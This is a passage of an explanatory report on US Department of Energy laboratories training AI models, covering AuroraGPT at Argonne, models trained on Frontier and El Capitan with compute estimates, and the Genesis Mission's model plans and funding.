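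Little of this scientific material seems to have reached the finished models. The three-stage 2B model was trained first on two public mixtures from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and then on mathematics and code collections released by NVIDIA. For AuroraGPT-7B, Foreman listed the Allen Institute's Dolma dataset in *Update README.md*, a change to the model card of a later version. Dolma contains scientific papers, but it also includes web pages, books and Wikipedia. The abstract of Foreman's February 2025 talk, *AuroraGPT*, described the model as trained on a large corpus of scientific literature, which is true only in the sense that it is also true of many general models.

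### Post-training and safety tests

A newly trained model only continues text, so if asked for the capital of France, it may reply with more quiz questions. Post-training teaches it to answer, usually by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then rewarding better responses. Argonne produced at least four post-trained versions of AuroraGPT-7B, at least one of them on Polaris, an older Argonne machine with NVIDIA chips. The model card for one version lists Tulu 3, a public set of conversations, as its fine-tuning data. The card's title still contains the template placeholder "Model ID", and Hugging Face, which hosts the model, counted 26 downloads in a month.

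The methods now run on Aurora as well. Simini (2026), in *LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned a small outside model on four nodes in about 36 minutes. He also used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Qwen on arithmetic puzzles, raising its average reward from 0.23 to 0.71 in 26 minutes on one node. Simini's examples for the course did not use AuroraGPT.

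Argonne planned safety evaluation from the start. One of the project's eight working groups handles evaluation and safety. According to Foreman's 2025 talk, its remit includes trustworthiness, privacy and machine ethics. Thakur names three sets of tests. DecodingTrust and TrustLLM cover matters such as toxic output and privacy, and WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons. He gives no AuroraGPT scores on them, and Argonne does not appear to have published any elsewhere. The model card has no safety section either.

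The group's best-developed work is EAIRA, a method for assessing how well models serve as research assistants. It combines multiple-choice questions, open-ended tasks and sessions with working scientists. At the largest session, on 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Argonne staff also worked with domain scientists on *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026).

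The missing scores matter mainly as a precedent, because Argonne made the models available to researchers without any visible rule about which tests a model had to pass first. They matter little for AuroraGPT itself, because its models are small, were trained mostly on public data, and are less of a misuse concern than the much stronger open models that companies have released.

### The inference service

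Researchers can use AuroraGPT through an Argonne service that runs trained models for them. In September 2025, Thakur counted about 30 models on the service, including four versions of AuroraGPT. The service had answered more than 8.7 million requests, but his total does not show how many went to AuroraGPT. At that time, only people with Argonne or ALCF accounts could use the service.

Argonne formally launched its AI inference service in May 2026. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) lists its models as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which all have public weights, along with AuroraGPT and models for particular sciences. Scientists at eight other DOE laboratories were already using the service. MeriTalk's *DOE's Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers* reports Argonne's argument that companies may change the models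 they host without notice, while a laboratory can keep a version fixed so that scientists can more easily repeat their results. That argument supports running models at a laboratory, but it applies equally to a downloaded Llama model and to AuroraGPT.

Azhar reports in *Argonne Expands AI Inference Infrastructure as Scientific Demand Grows* that demand for Argonne's inference service has grown enough for the lab to add hardware. AuroraGPT may have contributed little to that demand directly, but its inference team helped build the service.

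### A failed frontier bid or a training ground

Judged literally against its 2023 announcement, AuroraGPT would be a failure. Nearly three years later, Argonne's largest finished model had less than 1% of the announced parameters, the 20B run was 13% complete, and the multimodal models due in 2025/26 had not appeared among the project's main training runs. According to Jon Peddie Research, Argonne itself, not just the press, had said that the 2023 tests would pave the way to training trillions of parameters on more than 10,000 nodes.

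But Argonne never organised the project to compete at the frontier. It funded the work from its internal research budget and set written targets well below frontier compute. Thakur's list of intended outcomes begins with datasets and software, and the models it includes are "research grade" rather than leading ones. Judged by those goals, the project has delivered a good deal. Foreman's launch software runs the same training code on Intel, NVIDIA and AMD machines, including the Frontier supercomputer. His team used related tools to train AERIS, a weather model, in versions of up to 80 billion parameters, and reached 10.21 exaflops on about 121,000 half-GPUs, nearly all of Aurora. Argonne staff have also used workshops and the laboratory's summer course to teach what they learned.

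Some of these skills may not transfer to Argonne's next large systems, Solstice and Equinox, which will use NVIDIA chips. Foreman warns that the settings for communication between chips and the choice of optimizer need retuning for each machine. The methods for restarting jobs, checking updates and preparing data should carry over.

AuroraGPT has so far done more to train engineers than to test whether a laboratory's data make a better model. According to Thakur, one of the project's aims is to assess what scientific papers and databases add to ordinary web text. The July 2024 plan would have allowed a direct comparison, since two of the three 7B models were to train on Aurora, one with extra scientific data and one without. Argonne does not appear to have published the result. FASST's case for government models rested heavily on the value of DOE's scientific data, which AuroraGPT has not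 yet tested.

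## Foundation models trained on Frontier and El Capitan

Researchers were publishing language models trained on Frontier by 2023, and the largest finished training run there used more compute than any finished AuroraGPT run. The machine's most publicised result, a trillion-parameter model, was only a speed test. Much less is public about El Capitan, the NNSA machine at Lawrence Livermore. The best-documented AI project there ran an existing model rather than training one.

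### Ten steps of a trillion-parameter model

Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, ran a one-trillion-parameter model for ten training steps to measure its speed, and wrote that they had not set out to train any model to completion. Data Center Knowledge's *AI's New Frontier* (2024) nevertheless reported that Oak Ridge scientists had trained the model on just 8% of Frontier. According to OLCF's *Frontier could fuel the next generation of AI for open science*, the tests took a few hours and used about 100 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the data needed. That fraction assumes a full run of a trillion tokens. The example in Dash and colleagues' paper uses 20 trillion, which would make the fraction one part in 200,000.

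The tests also used less of the machine than the press reported. AMD's software treats each half of an MI250X chip as a separate GPU, and Dash and colleagues count GPUs that way. Their largest test ran on 3,072 half-chips, which is 1,536 chips or 384 nodes, about 4% of Frontier. The reported 8% probably came from dividing 3,072 by the number of whole chips in Frontier.

The team wanted to find the fastest way to train such a model. Training a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just above frontier scale, so small losses of efficiency waste a lot of machine time. The team first had to adapt Megatron-DeepSpeed, the framework that Argonne also adapted for its Intel chips, because it contains CUDA code that AMD chips cannot run. They translated this code into HIP, AMD's equivalent, and worked with AMD on replacements for NVIDIA's supporting libraries. An AMD version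 of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute how the tokens in a passage relate to one another, increased training speed by up to 30%.

### Splitting a model across chips

Just holding a trillion-parameter model in memory during training took about 220 half-chips, so Dash and colleagues combined several ways of dividing the model.

Tensor parallelism divides each layer of a model among a group of half-chips. Each half-chip holds a slice of the layer's matrices and computes part of the answer, and the group adds up the parts before moving to the next layer. The chips communicate constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters a great deal. On Frontier, the links between the two halves of a chip are the fastest and those between nodes are the slowest. When the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on eight half-chips, training slowed as they cut each layer into more slices. They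 concluded that a layer should never span more than one node.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to different groups of chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line. The trillion-parameter model had 128 layers in 64 stages, so each node held two layers, sliced eight ways. The weakness of an assembly line is that the last station has nothing to do at the start of a batch and the first has nothing to do at the end. The wasted share is roughly

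(number of stages − 1) ÷ number of micro-batches

where a micro-batch is the small piece of the batch that moves along the line at one time. With 64 stages and 1,600 micro-batches of one text sequence each, the waste is about 4%. Fewer micro-batches would leave more chips idle, so long pipelines need large batches.

Data parallelism runs copies of the model on different text. After each step the copies average their corrections so that they stay identical. One copy of the trillion-parameter model filled 64 nodes, and the largest test ran six copies. Ordinary data parallelism wastes memory because every copy stores the same values. Sharded data parallelism divides some of these values among the copies. The team used a form that shards only the optimizer's running averages. Stronger forms also shard the parameters, and the chips gather each layer from one another just before they need it.

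The best mixture depends on the model and the machine, so the team used a program called DeepHyper to search for it for a 175-billion-parameter model. DeepHyper picked a combination of settings, tested it on up to 16 nodes for at most 20 minutes, and used the result to choose the next one. Many of the early trials ran out of memory. Micro-batch size had the largest effect on speed, and sharding had the smallest.

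### Speed and scaling

A half-chip's peak speed is 191.5 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Dash and colleagues reached 38% of that peak with a 22-billion-parameter model, 36% with 175 billion parameters and 32% with a trillion. Xiao Wang of Oak Ridge told OLCF that this left about 70% of the computing power "on the floor". These percentages of peak are still within the range that Epoch AI considers typical.

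At the speed measured in the trillion-parameter test, a project with 2 million node-hours, the top of INCITE's expected range, could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a more realistic estimate than the 5.5 × 10^24 that more generous assumptions give. The 384 nodes in the test would have needed about 20 years to complete the full run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Scaling efficiency measures how much of the ideal benefit a program gets from extra chips. To test weak scaling, the team raised the number of half-chips from 1,024 to 3,072 and the batch size by the same factor, so each half-chip had the same amount of work. Every half-chip kept its full speed, an efficiency of 100%. To test strong scaling, they kept the batch at about 8,000 sequences and spread it over more half-chips. Efficiency was 87% for the trillion-parameter model on 3,072 half-chips and 90% for the 175-billion-parameter model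 on 1,024.

The weak-scaling result makes the machine look more capable than it is because, as Argonne also found, a batch can only grow so far. Six copies with 1,600 sequences each make a batch of 9,600. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, that is nearly 20 million tokens per step, more than the 16 million in the largest batch Dash and colleagues knew of for an open language model. They named divergence at large batch sizes, where the loss climbs instead of falling, as a major obstacle to using a large part of Frontier for one model. Their timing tests ran for only ten steps, too few to show whether the loss would diverge. The tests were also too short to show whether the model could learn in FP16, the number format they used, which OLCF warns can stop some models from learning.

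### Language models trained to completion

FORGE is a family of language models for science, built at Oak Ridge (Yin, Dash and colleagues, *FORGE*, 2023). The team trained the models on up to 257 billion tokens from more than 200 million scientific articles. They released 13 models, six of which have 1.44 billion parameters and cover one field each, such as biology or materials science. Their abstract lists the largest model at 26 billion parameters, but the largest one they released has 22.4 billion.

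Yin and colleagues found that the FORGE models performed as well as or better than comparable models of the time. The only sample on the project page, which they chose themselves, is less impressive. In it, a FORGE model continues a sentence about the uses of high-entropy alloys by listing steels and "metal alloys", and it omits several words. One sample proves little, but a laboratory would not expect much help from a model that writes like this.

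FORGE has been more useful as a benchmark, and OLCF's *FORGE* makes it one of the tests for Frontier's successor. A candidate machine has to train the 22.4-billion-parameter model, with its design unchanged, on all 257 billion tokens, and should reach a loss below 1.67. Frontier processes 261,000 tokens per second on 128 nodes. At that rate the run takes 11 days and about 35,000 node-hours, or 5% of a median INCITE award. That speed is 18% of the chips' peak, well below the share reached in the later timing study with a model of nearly the same size.

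*Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024), a follow-up study, compared two common designs for MatGPT, a set of language models for materials science. The researchers used large batches because Frontier has plenty of chips and memory but a slower network than machines built for AI. To keep large batches from harming the models, they chose LAMB, an optimizer that adjusts the size of the weight updates separately for each layer.

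The largest completed training run on Frontier with published figures seems to be that of Huginn, a language model described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025). The academic team came mostly from the University of Maryland, with two members from Lawrence Livermore. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, but Huginn repeats the middle four of its eight layers, 32 times on average during training. This is meant to let the model do more computation on a hard question without writing out its reasoning.

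The team used 4,096 half-chips on 512 nodes, about 5% of Frontier, and trained the model on 795 billion tokens. Training took 21 jobs of up to 12 hours each, most of them in early December 2024. Two earlier attempts had failed. In the first, Huginn's internal state became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loop, so extra repetitions did not improve its answers. Small test models had shown neither problem, much as Argonne's smaller models had not shown what went wrong in its 80-billion-parameter run.

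The finished model has 3.5 billion parameters and scored 70% on ARC-Easy, the school science test that Argonne also uses. With only one pass through the loop, it scored 35%. The loop helped most with arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Geiping and colleagues measured 42% with 32 passes and zero with one. Huginn beat some older open models twice its size and roughly matched the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute. The design looks promising for reasoning, but Huginn's general knowledge was weak. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge where guessing earns 25%, it scored 31%, against 61% for a later OLMo trained on five times as much text.

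### The compute of the largest run

The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP for Huginn. This is far too low because the formula assumes that a model uses each parameter once per token, but Huginn uses the parameters in its loop 32 times.

*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) gives a formula for models of this kind:

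training compute = (6 × N₁ + 2 × N₂) × tokens

N₁ is the number of parameters that receive corrections, and N₂ is the number used only in the forward calculation. Both include a parameter again each time it is used. Huginn has about 1.5 billion parameters outside the loop and 1.5 billion inside it. The remaining 0.5 billion turn tokens into numbers and are left out of both totals. Its team corrected only the last eight repetitions of the loop and left the other 24 uncorrected, so N₁ is 1.5 + 8 × 1.5 = 13.5 billion and N₂ is 24 × 1.5 = 36 billion. Each token then takes 153 billion operations, and 795 billion tokens take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

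Measured hardware performance provides a check on this result. Geiping and colleagues measured 52 to 64 teraflops per half-chip and 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second, which works out to about 210 billion operations per token, or 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Part of the difference between the two totals probably comes from a memory-saving technique in which the chips discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. The team's own comparison with an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model implies 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

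| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Frontier | 3.5 billion | 795 billion | 1.2–1.7 × 10^23 |
| FORGE, largest | Frontier | 22.4 billion | 257 billion | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| FORGE, second largest | Frontier | 13 billion | 257 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | Summit | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 |

The last row comes from *RedPajama* (2024), a paper on an open dataset and the models trained on it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Summit, Oak Ridge's earlier machine with NVIDIA chips, took more compute than the largest FORGE model trained on Frontier. Even Huginn used at most about twice as much compute as Argonne's largest finished run. Its total was less than one-fiftieth of 10^25 FLOP and at most about 1/600 of 10^26 FLOP.

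### Weather and materials models

Domain models have used much more of Frontier at once. In *ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a weather and climate forecasting model in versions of up to 113 billion parameters. In speed tests on up to 49,152 half-chips, 65% of the machine, they sustained between 684 petaflops and 1.6 exaflops, with a scaling efficiency of 41% to 85%. They called ORBIT a thousand times larger than existing climate models, but in its next paper the Oak Ridge group put it at more than 100 times the typical size. The 113-billion-parameter version seems to have been used only for speed tests, since Oak Ridge does not appear to have published a forecast from a finished model of that size.

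The follow-up, *ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), sharpens coarse climate maps, a task called downscaling. A global model may produce one value for every 50 kilometres, but flood planners need much finer detail. Earlier AI methods enlarged the coarse map and then ran a large network over the result. These networks compare every patch of the map with every other patch, so doubling the number of patches quadruples the work. *ORBIT-2* runs the large network on the coarse map instead and enlarges the map with a second network that needs much less computation. The large network only has to learn to correct the second one's errors. *ORBIT-2* also cuts the map into overlapping tiles and processes each on its own half-chip, on the reasoning that rain in one valley depends little on patches far away.

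The group reports 1.8 exaflops on 32,768 half-chips with up to 10 billion parameters, and a strong scaling efficiency of 92% to 98%. Tiling explains much of this efficiency, since chips working on separate tiles exchange little data. ORBIT-2 also handled 4.2 billion patches at once, against a previous record of 188,000, but the model that did so had only 9.5 million parameters. On a 7-kilometre map of the continental United States, ORBIT-2's results explained 98% of the variation in observed rainfall and 99% for temperature.

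Oak Ridge and AMD researchers trained a model to predict how strongly atoms in a molecule or crystal attract each other. Quantum-mechanical calculations of this attraction are accurate but slow, and a trained network can approximate them far faster. In *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data*, Lupo Pasini, Choi and colleagues (2026) combined 16 public datasets containing 467 million different structures and more than 85 elements. The datasets use different approximations, so the same molecule can have a different energy in each.

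Their model, built with software called HydraGNN, copes with this by sharing most of its layers across all the data and giving each dataset its own output. For a new material, a small extra network looks at which elements are present and blends the 16 outputs:

E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w₁₆E₁₆

Here E₁ to E₁₆ are the energies that the 16 outputs predict, and the weights w₁ to w₁₆ add up to one. The weights depend on the elements but not on the atoms' positions, so the forces remain consistent with the blended energy.

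The HydraGNN team tried six designs on Frontier, then trained the best candidates on 2,048 nodes for equal time. The winner is a small network with two main blocks, 337 channels wide. Once trained, it screened 1.1 billion structures in about 50 seconds on nearly all of Frontier, whereas training used less than a quarter of the machine. HydraGNN's advantage over other pretrained models varied across 12 tasks.

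*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes an earlier-stage project, a satellite-image model called MODIS-FM. An Oak Ridge collaboration trained versions with 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters to choose the settings for a larger final model.

### El Capitan and Tuolumne

The NNSA funds El Capitan for national security simulations. *Scaling El Capitan* (2025), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), lists AI training as one reason to run large sets of simulations on the machine. Repeating a simulation many times with different inputs shows how uncertain its results are and gives an AI model examples to learn from. Such a model imitates a physics code and has little in common with a chatbot. LLNL uses El Capitan's sister machine, Tuolumne, for unclassified research.

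El Capitan would suit larger models too. Its AMD MI300A chips are newer than Frontier's, and in November 2025 LLNL reported that the machine led both the usual supercomputer ranking and a mixed-precision benchmark, which tests the low-precision arithmetic used in AI.

The main public AI project on El Capitan predicted the shapes of proteins. Experiments have determined too few protein structures to train a modern prediction model, so developers add millions of structures predicted by an existing model to the training data, a method called distillation. LLNL wanted an open model for this because the terms of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold forbid using its predictions this way. Staff from LLNL and AMD built ElMerFold, which runs the open model OpenFold on El Capitan and Tuolumne 17 times faster than the original software. It produced more than 41 million structures.

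This work was inference, which means running a trained model without changing its parameters. The predictions were meant for training OpenFold3, which was a separate step. The OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group, released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, trained on more than 300,000 experimental structures and over 13 million synthetic ones. Even if all the synthetic structures came from Livermore, the preview used only about a third of those ElMerFold predicted.

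Livermore could publish this work because, according to LLNL's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025), the team did it before the laboratory dedicated El Capitan to national security. During a new supercomputer's shakedown period, engineers run demanding programs to find faults, and ElMerFold exposed hardware bottlenecks that LLNL and AMD then fixed.

Since then, the public has learned almost nothing about AI on El Capitan. Researchers get free computing time on Frontier on condition that they publish, but weapons scientists don't have to publish. Classification can hide a model's size, training data, compute and test results, and even its existence. The NNSA may train only small models that imitate simulations, which would fit its published purposes. It could also have trained a large language model on weapons data without leaving any public trace, so the lack of published results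 is not evidence either way. Some of the AI on the weapons laboratories' machines comes from companies, and the Genesis Mission has expanded such arrangements.

### AMD chips and shared time

AMD's chips do not explain why Frontier's finished models are small. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) describes a 34-billion-parameter model that researchers trained on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with the same MI250X chips. Developers have had more success with later AMD chips. Based on ZAYA1, a model trained on 12 trillion tokens, *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) calls the MI300X ready for "frontier-scale training", though that many tokens alone do not make a run frontier-scale. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters that matches or beats comparable open models in its developers'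 own tests. The developers trained it entirely on AMD chips and released the code and the weights from every stage.

Software and communication have caused more trouble. Huginn ran at 109 teraflops per half-chip on one Frontier node, but at only 52 to 64 on 512 nodes. Geiping and colleagues had to write their own code for averaging gradients across copies of the model to avoid a critical fault in AMD's communication software or links. The Poro team had the same network capacity per node and found that communication slowed training very little. The difference may come from job size and from the software, which each team had to tune itself.

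Sharing the machine affected Huginn more directly. The team had enough time to train one large model and could not test whether its mixture of training data was good. Developers usually improve the final model by shrinking the corrections late in training, but this requires knowing when training will end. Geiping and colleagues kept the corrections the same size so they could add another 12-hour job whenever time became available. Afterwards they imitated the missing final phase by averaging the model's last 75 saved copies. Its score on the arithmetic problems rose from 42% to 47%, although they also doubled the number of loops for that test.

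*Democratizing AI* (2025), which describes an open training framework, reports large differences in speed between identical runs on Berkeley's Perlmutter and the Swiss machine Alps, even when the entire system was reserved. The suspected causes were network congestion or a slow file system.

Shared time does not fully explain the modest scale, however. Huginn's 21 jobs used at most 129,000 node-hours, and the median 2026 INCITE award on Frontier would have covered that five times over. No group seems to have spent a full award on one language model.

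## The Genesis Mission's plans for models

The Genesis Mission took over FASST's laboratories, data and supercomputers. FASST's designers wanted DOE to train leading models of its own, but under Genesis, DOE relies on American companies for the strongest general models and trains its own mainly for particular kinds of scientific data. Rick Stevens, who helped design FASST, now directs the consortium that develops AI methods for Genesis, so new planners alone do not explain the change.

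### Executive Order 14363

President Trump signed the order that created the mission on 24 November 2025. The official text, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to set up an American Science and Security Platform. The platform has to combine six things:

- supercomputers and secure cloud systems
- AI frameworks, including agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out a series of steps
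- predictive and simulation tools
- foundation models for particular sciences
- access to scientific datasets
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing

The order mentions training AI models twice. Its opening section calls for using federal datasets to train "scientific foundation models", and a later clause requires computers capable of "large-scale model training". The order does not define "large-scale" or set any target in parameters or FLOP. The only foundation models the platform must include are "domain-specific".

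The order does not require DOE to train a general model at frontier scale. The Secretary of Energy could probably train one under it, since it does not limit a model's size. The Senate's original FASST bill was more demanding, because it gave DOE three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models. The order also provides no money, so DOE has to carry it out with whatever Congress appropriates.

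Most of the deadlines concern lists, plans and reviews. Counting from the day of signing gives these dates:

| Deadline | Date | What DOE had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing, storage and networks, including companies' |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more datasets |
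| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on one challenge |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the President, and again every year |

DOE has done at least some of this. In November 2026, FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that the department had unveiled the platform and chosen teams to work on some of the challenges. It is harder to establish whether DOE met each deadline, because the order does not require it to publish its reviews or its annual report. The annual report goes to the President through his science adviser and budget director, whereas the Senate bill would have sent FASST's reports to Congress. The 270-day deadline was difficult to miss, since DOE only had to "seek to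 demonstrate" a working platform, and only if it had the funds.

### Company models, domain models and agents

The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team* divides the mission's models into three lines. The first consists of frontier reasoning models that DOE and the NNSA have tuned. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in many steps before answering, and tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller amount of new data.

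The second line consists of domain models for materials, chemistry, physics, biology and control systems, along with surrogates, which are neural networks that imitate slow physics simulations. DOE is adapting existing models and training new ones. The fact sheet doesn't give the models' sizes, but Oak Ridge's models for weather and for the forces between atoms are examples of this type of model.

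Agent frameworks are the third line, and they connect the other two. If a team wants a lighter alloy for a turbine blade, for example, a reasoning model could propose candidate mixtures and pass them to a domain model that predicts their strength. It could then run a detailed simulation of the best few, order a laboratory test, and use the result to revise its proposals. The reasoning model can leave strength predictions to the domain model. It needs to choose sensible steps and detect results that look wrong, which is the sort of ability that companies have spent heavily to develop.

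These agents do nearly the same jobs as the "knowledge integration" model that Stevens planned for FASST, but DOE builds them on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". DOE therefore dropped the FASST model that most resembled a commercial frontier model and kept the specialised ones.

This division has technical as well as financial reasons. Much of the data from DOE's facilities is not text. X-ray sources produce images, and fusion experiments produce thousands of sensor readings per second. A language model can learn from papers about those experiments, but learning from the raw measurements usually takes a network designed for them. Companies have less reason to build such networks, as FASST's supporters argued.

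The fact sheet also promises a searchable repository of models and agents, and open tools to test each model's robustness, scientific validity and safety. It does not name any company or specify a result that a model must achieve before researchers can use it.

### ModCon and its seedling teams

The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, develops the methods and software that the mission's model teams share. Its leaders presented it in the Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026), a set of slides from May 2026. All 17 national laboratories are partners, along with companies and universities. Stevens is the director, Court Corley of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is his deputy, and Ian Foster, one of AuroraGPT's leaders, heads the work on agents.

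ModCon has four core teams. One conducts AI research and development for the whole mission, another finds datasets and sets standards for them, a third works out how scientists should use AI in their daily work, and the fourth negotiates partnerships and intellectual property. The research team has six groups, covering evaluation, agents, security and safety, data preparation, self-improving models and multimodal reasoning. Training a large general model is not the stated subject of any of these groups, which is the clearest sign that DOE plans to build on general models developed by others.

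Data preparation takes up much of the effort. Stefan Wild, who leads the research team, said in a Berkeley Lab Q&A that its tools include a set of agents that judge whether a dataset is fit for training and then convert the raw data. ModCon also employs "data detectives", researchers who find and describe data that other teams could use. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and the mission's director, told FedScoop that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard but that a huge amount of work remained. FASST's planners had reached the same view of DOE's data two years earlier.

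Wild also runs the Genesis Mission Proving Ground, a suite of tests for models and agents. Its measures include robustness and several kinds of scientific validity. The Proving Ground could help show whether training on DOE's data makes a model better at science, which remained unclear after AuroraGPT, but Wild's group would have to publish results for both a tuned model and the original.

The slides also list 16 "seedling" teams, early projects that helped DOE to work out what the platform needed:

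| Field | Teams and lead laboratories |
|---|---|
| Computing and chips | AIForHPC, Microelectronics, AI4Quantum and AlphaFold for Microelectronics (Argonne); AXESS (Fermilab) |
| Energy | COMB-FLOW, on combustion (Argonne); GridAI (National Renewable Energy Laboratory); Prometheus, on nuclear power (Idaho); Fusion-FM (Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory) |
| Materials | CM2US, on critical minerals (Argonne); MAIQMag/QCAD, on quantum magnets (Oak Ridge) |
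| Scientific facilities | SYNAPS-I, on X-ray light sources, and MOAT, on particle accelerators (Berkeley); ISAAC (SLAC) |
| Physics and biology | Quarks to Cosmos (Argonne); FAMOUS, on biological systems (Pacific Northwest) |

Argonne leads seven of the 16 teams, which may reflect its head start with AuroraGPT and Stevens's position. The list overlaps with his 11 candidate models from 2024 in subjects such as the power grid and biology. It has no team for weather or climate, although Oak Ridge's weather models are among the largest run on Frontier. None of the three weapons laboratories leads a team. The April fact sheet refers to models that the NNSA has tuned, so the weapons laboratories are presumably doing that work elsewhere, and the public can see little of it.

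ModCon's tools will run on the American Science Cloud, a network that links computers, data and experimental facilities at 12 laboratories. Its advertised services include "extreme-scale training", but the slides do not specify the scale of that training, ModCon's budget or the size of any model.

The term "self-improving" is just as vague. According to Berkeley Lab, ModCon will build and deploy self-improving models that use DOE's data and facilities. This could mean models that retrain on new experimental results, which laboratories have done on a small scale for years, or a system that rewrites its own code, which would raise much harder questions of control. ModCon has a security and safety group, led by Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest, but the slides do not explain what limits it would place on such a system.

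### Tuning instead of training

Tuning needs far less computing than training. For a trillion-parameter mixture of experts with 50 billion active parameters, tuning on 10 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute needed to train it on 10 trillion. At the speed Dash and colleagues measured for their trillion-parameter test, Frontier could do this tuning in about 1,700 node-hours, a little over a day on 64 nodes. That is a quarter of 1% of a median INCITE award.

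Tuning would take more computing time in practice. A mixture of experts may run less efficiently than the model in that test, and a team would tune a model many times before getting a satisfactory result. Reinforcement learning also takes computing time to generate the answers it rewards. Even so, a laboratory could tune dozens of large models in the time it would need to train one.

Access to the model is the harder part. The companies with the strongest models keep the weights private, so a laboratory that wants to tune one must either send its data to the company's servers or have the company install the weights on the laboratory's machine. If the data is classified, the weights must be installed at the laboratory unless the company has servers that the government has cleared to hold such data. A laboratory can start from an open-weight model instead, but it then gives up whatever lead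 the closed models have. DOE launched the mission's programme for open models in August 2026, and the mission has a first open model, Genesis-Science-1.

Tuning also changes how much the laboratory depends on its supplier. A laboratory that holds the weights of a tuned model can keep that version indefinitely, which is the advantage Argonne claims for its own inference service. But companies replace their leading models within months, and because tuning does not carry over, the laboratory must tune each new model or fall behind. Its prepared data and tests do carry over, which is a good reason for ModCon to spend so much effort on them.

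Stevens's argument that building models would equip DOE to advise regulators is weaker under this plan, because a laboratory that tunes a company's model learns something about how models behave but not what went into the original training or how the company made its choices. The risk that Divyansh Kaushik saw in FASST remains, since an adversary could also extract secrets from a company's model that a laboratory has tuned on classified data.

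Tuning a company's model also makes it less clear who is responsible for the result. The company, the operating contractor and DOE could each be considered "the developer". The company did nearly all of the training but may not know what the laboratory added.

Tuning may not matter much for most laboratory scientists. Berkeley Lab is working to give every employee access to frontier models, and a chemist can use one without further tuning for help with code or a literature search. DOE justifies tuning by its use in specialised tasks, but has so far published little evidence of how much it helps with them.

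### The money so far

In December 2025, DOE announced its first Genesis awards, worth more than $320 million across four initiatives, including the American Science Cloud. DOE drew on that year's tax and spending law and other appropriations, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The total therefore probably includes the $150 million that Congress had provided for scientific data and AI models.

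DOE then offered $293 million to teams working on the national challenges. Gil told a supercomputing conference that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in all 50 states, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) describes their purpose as developing AI-enabled scientific workflows. If DOE spends the whole $293 million on these projects, each will get about $1 million on average, which can pay for a small team to adapt existing models to a research problem but not to train a large one.

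The larger totals in circulation are mostly pledges:

| Amount | Source | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $320 million | DOE | First awards, four initiatives | Announced December 2025 |
| $293 million | DOE | Teams working on the national challenges | 297 projects started |
| $2.5 billion | Industry partners | Computing, model access and tokens | Pledged |
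| More than $5 billion | About 15 federal agencies | Work on a range of challenges | Pledged |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for 2027 | DOE's Office of AI and Quantum | Both chambers rejected it |
| Up to $467.8 million | Senate draft for 2027 | Genesis work in three DOE offices | Not passed |

These rows should not be added together, since the agencies' pledges may include DOE's own awards.

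Industry's pledged contributions have grown quickly. *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a page that the Department of Energy has kept up to date, lists a 22 July 2026 announcement of more than $800 million in partner commitments. By November the total was $2.5 billion, although the two totals may not count the same things. Over the same period, the mission's consortium of outside organisations grew from about 40 members to about 70, according to FedScoop.

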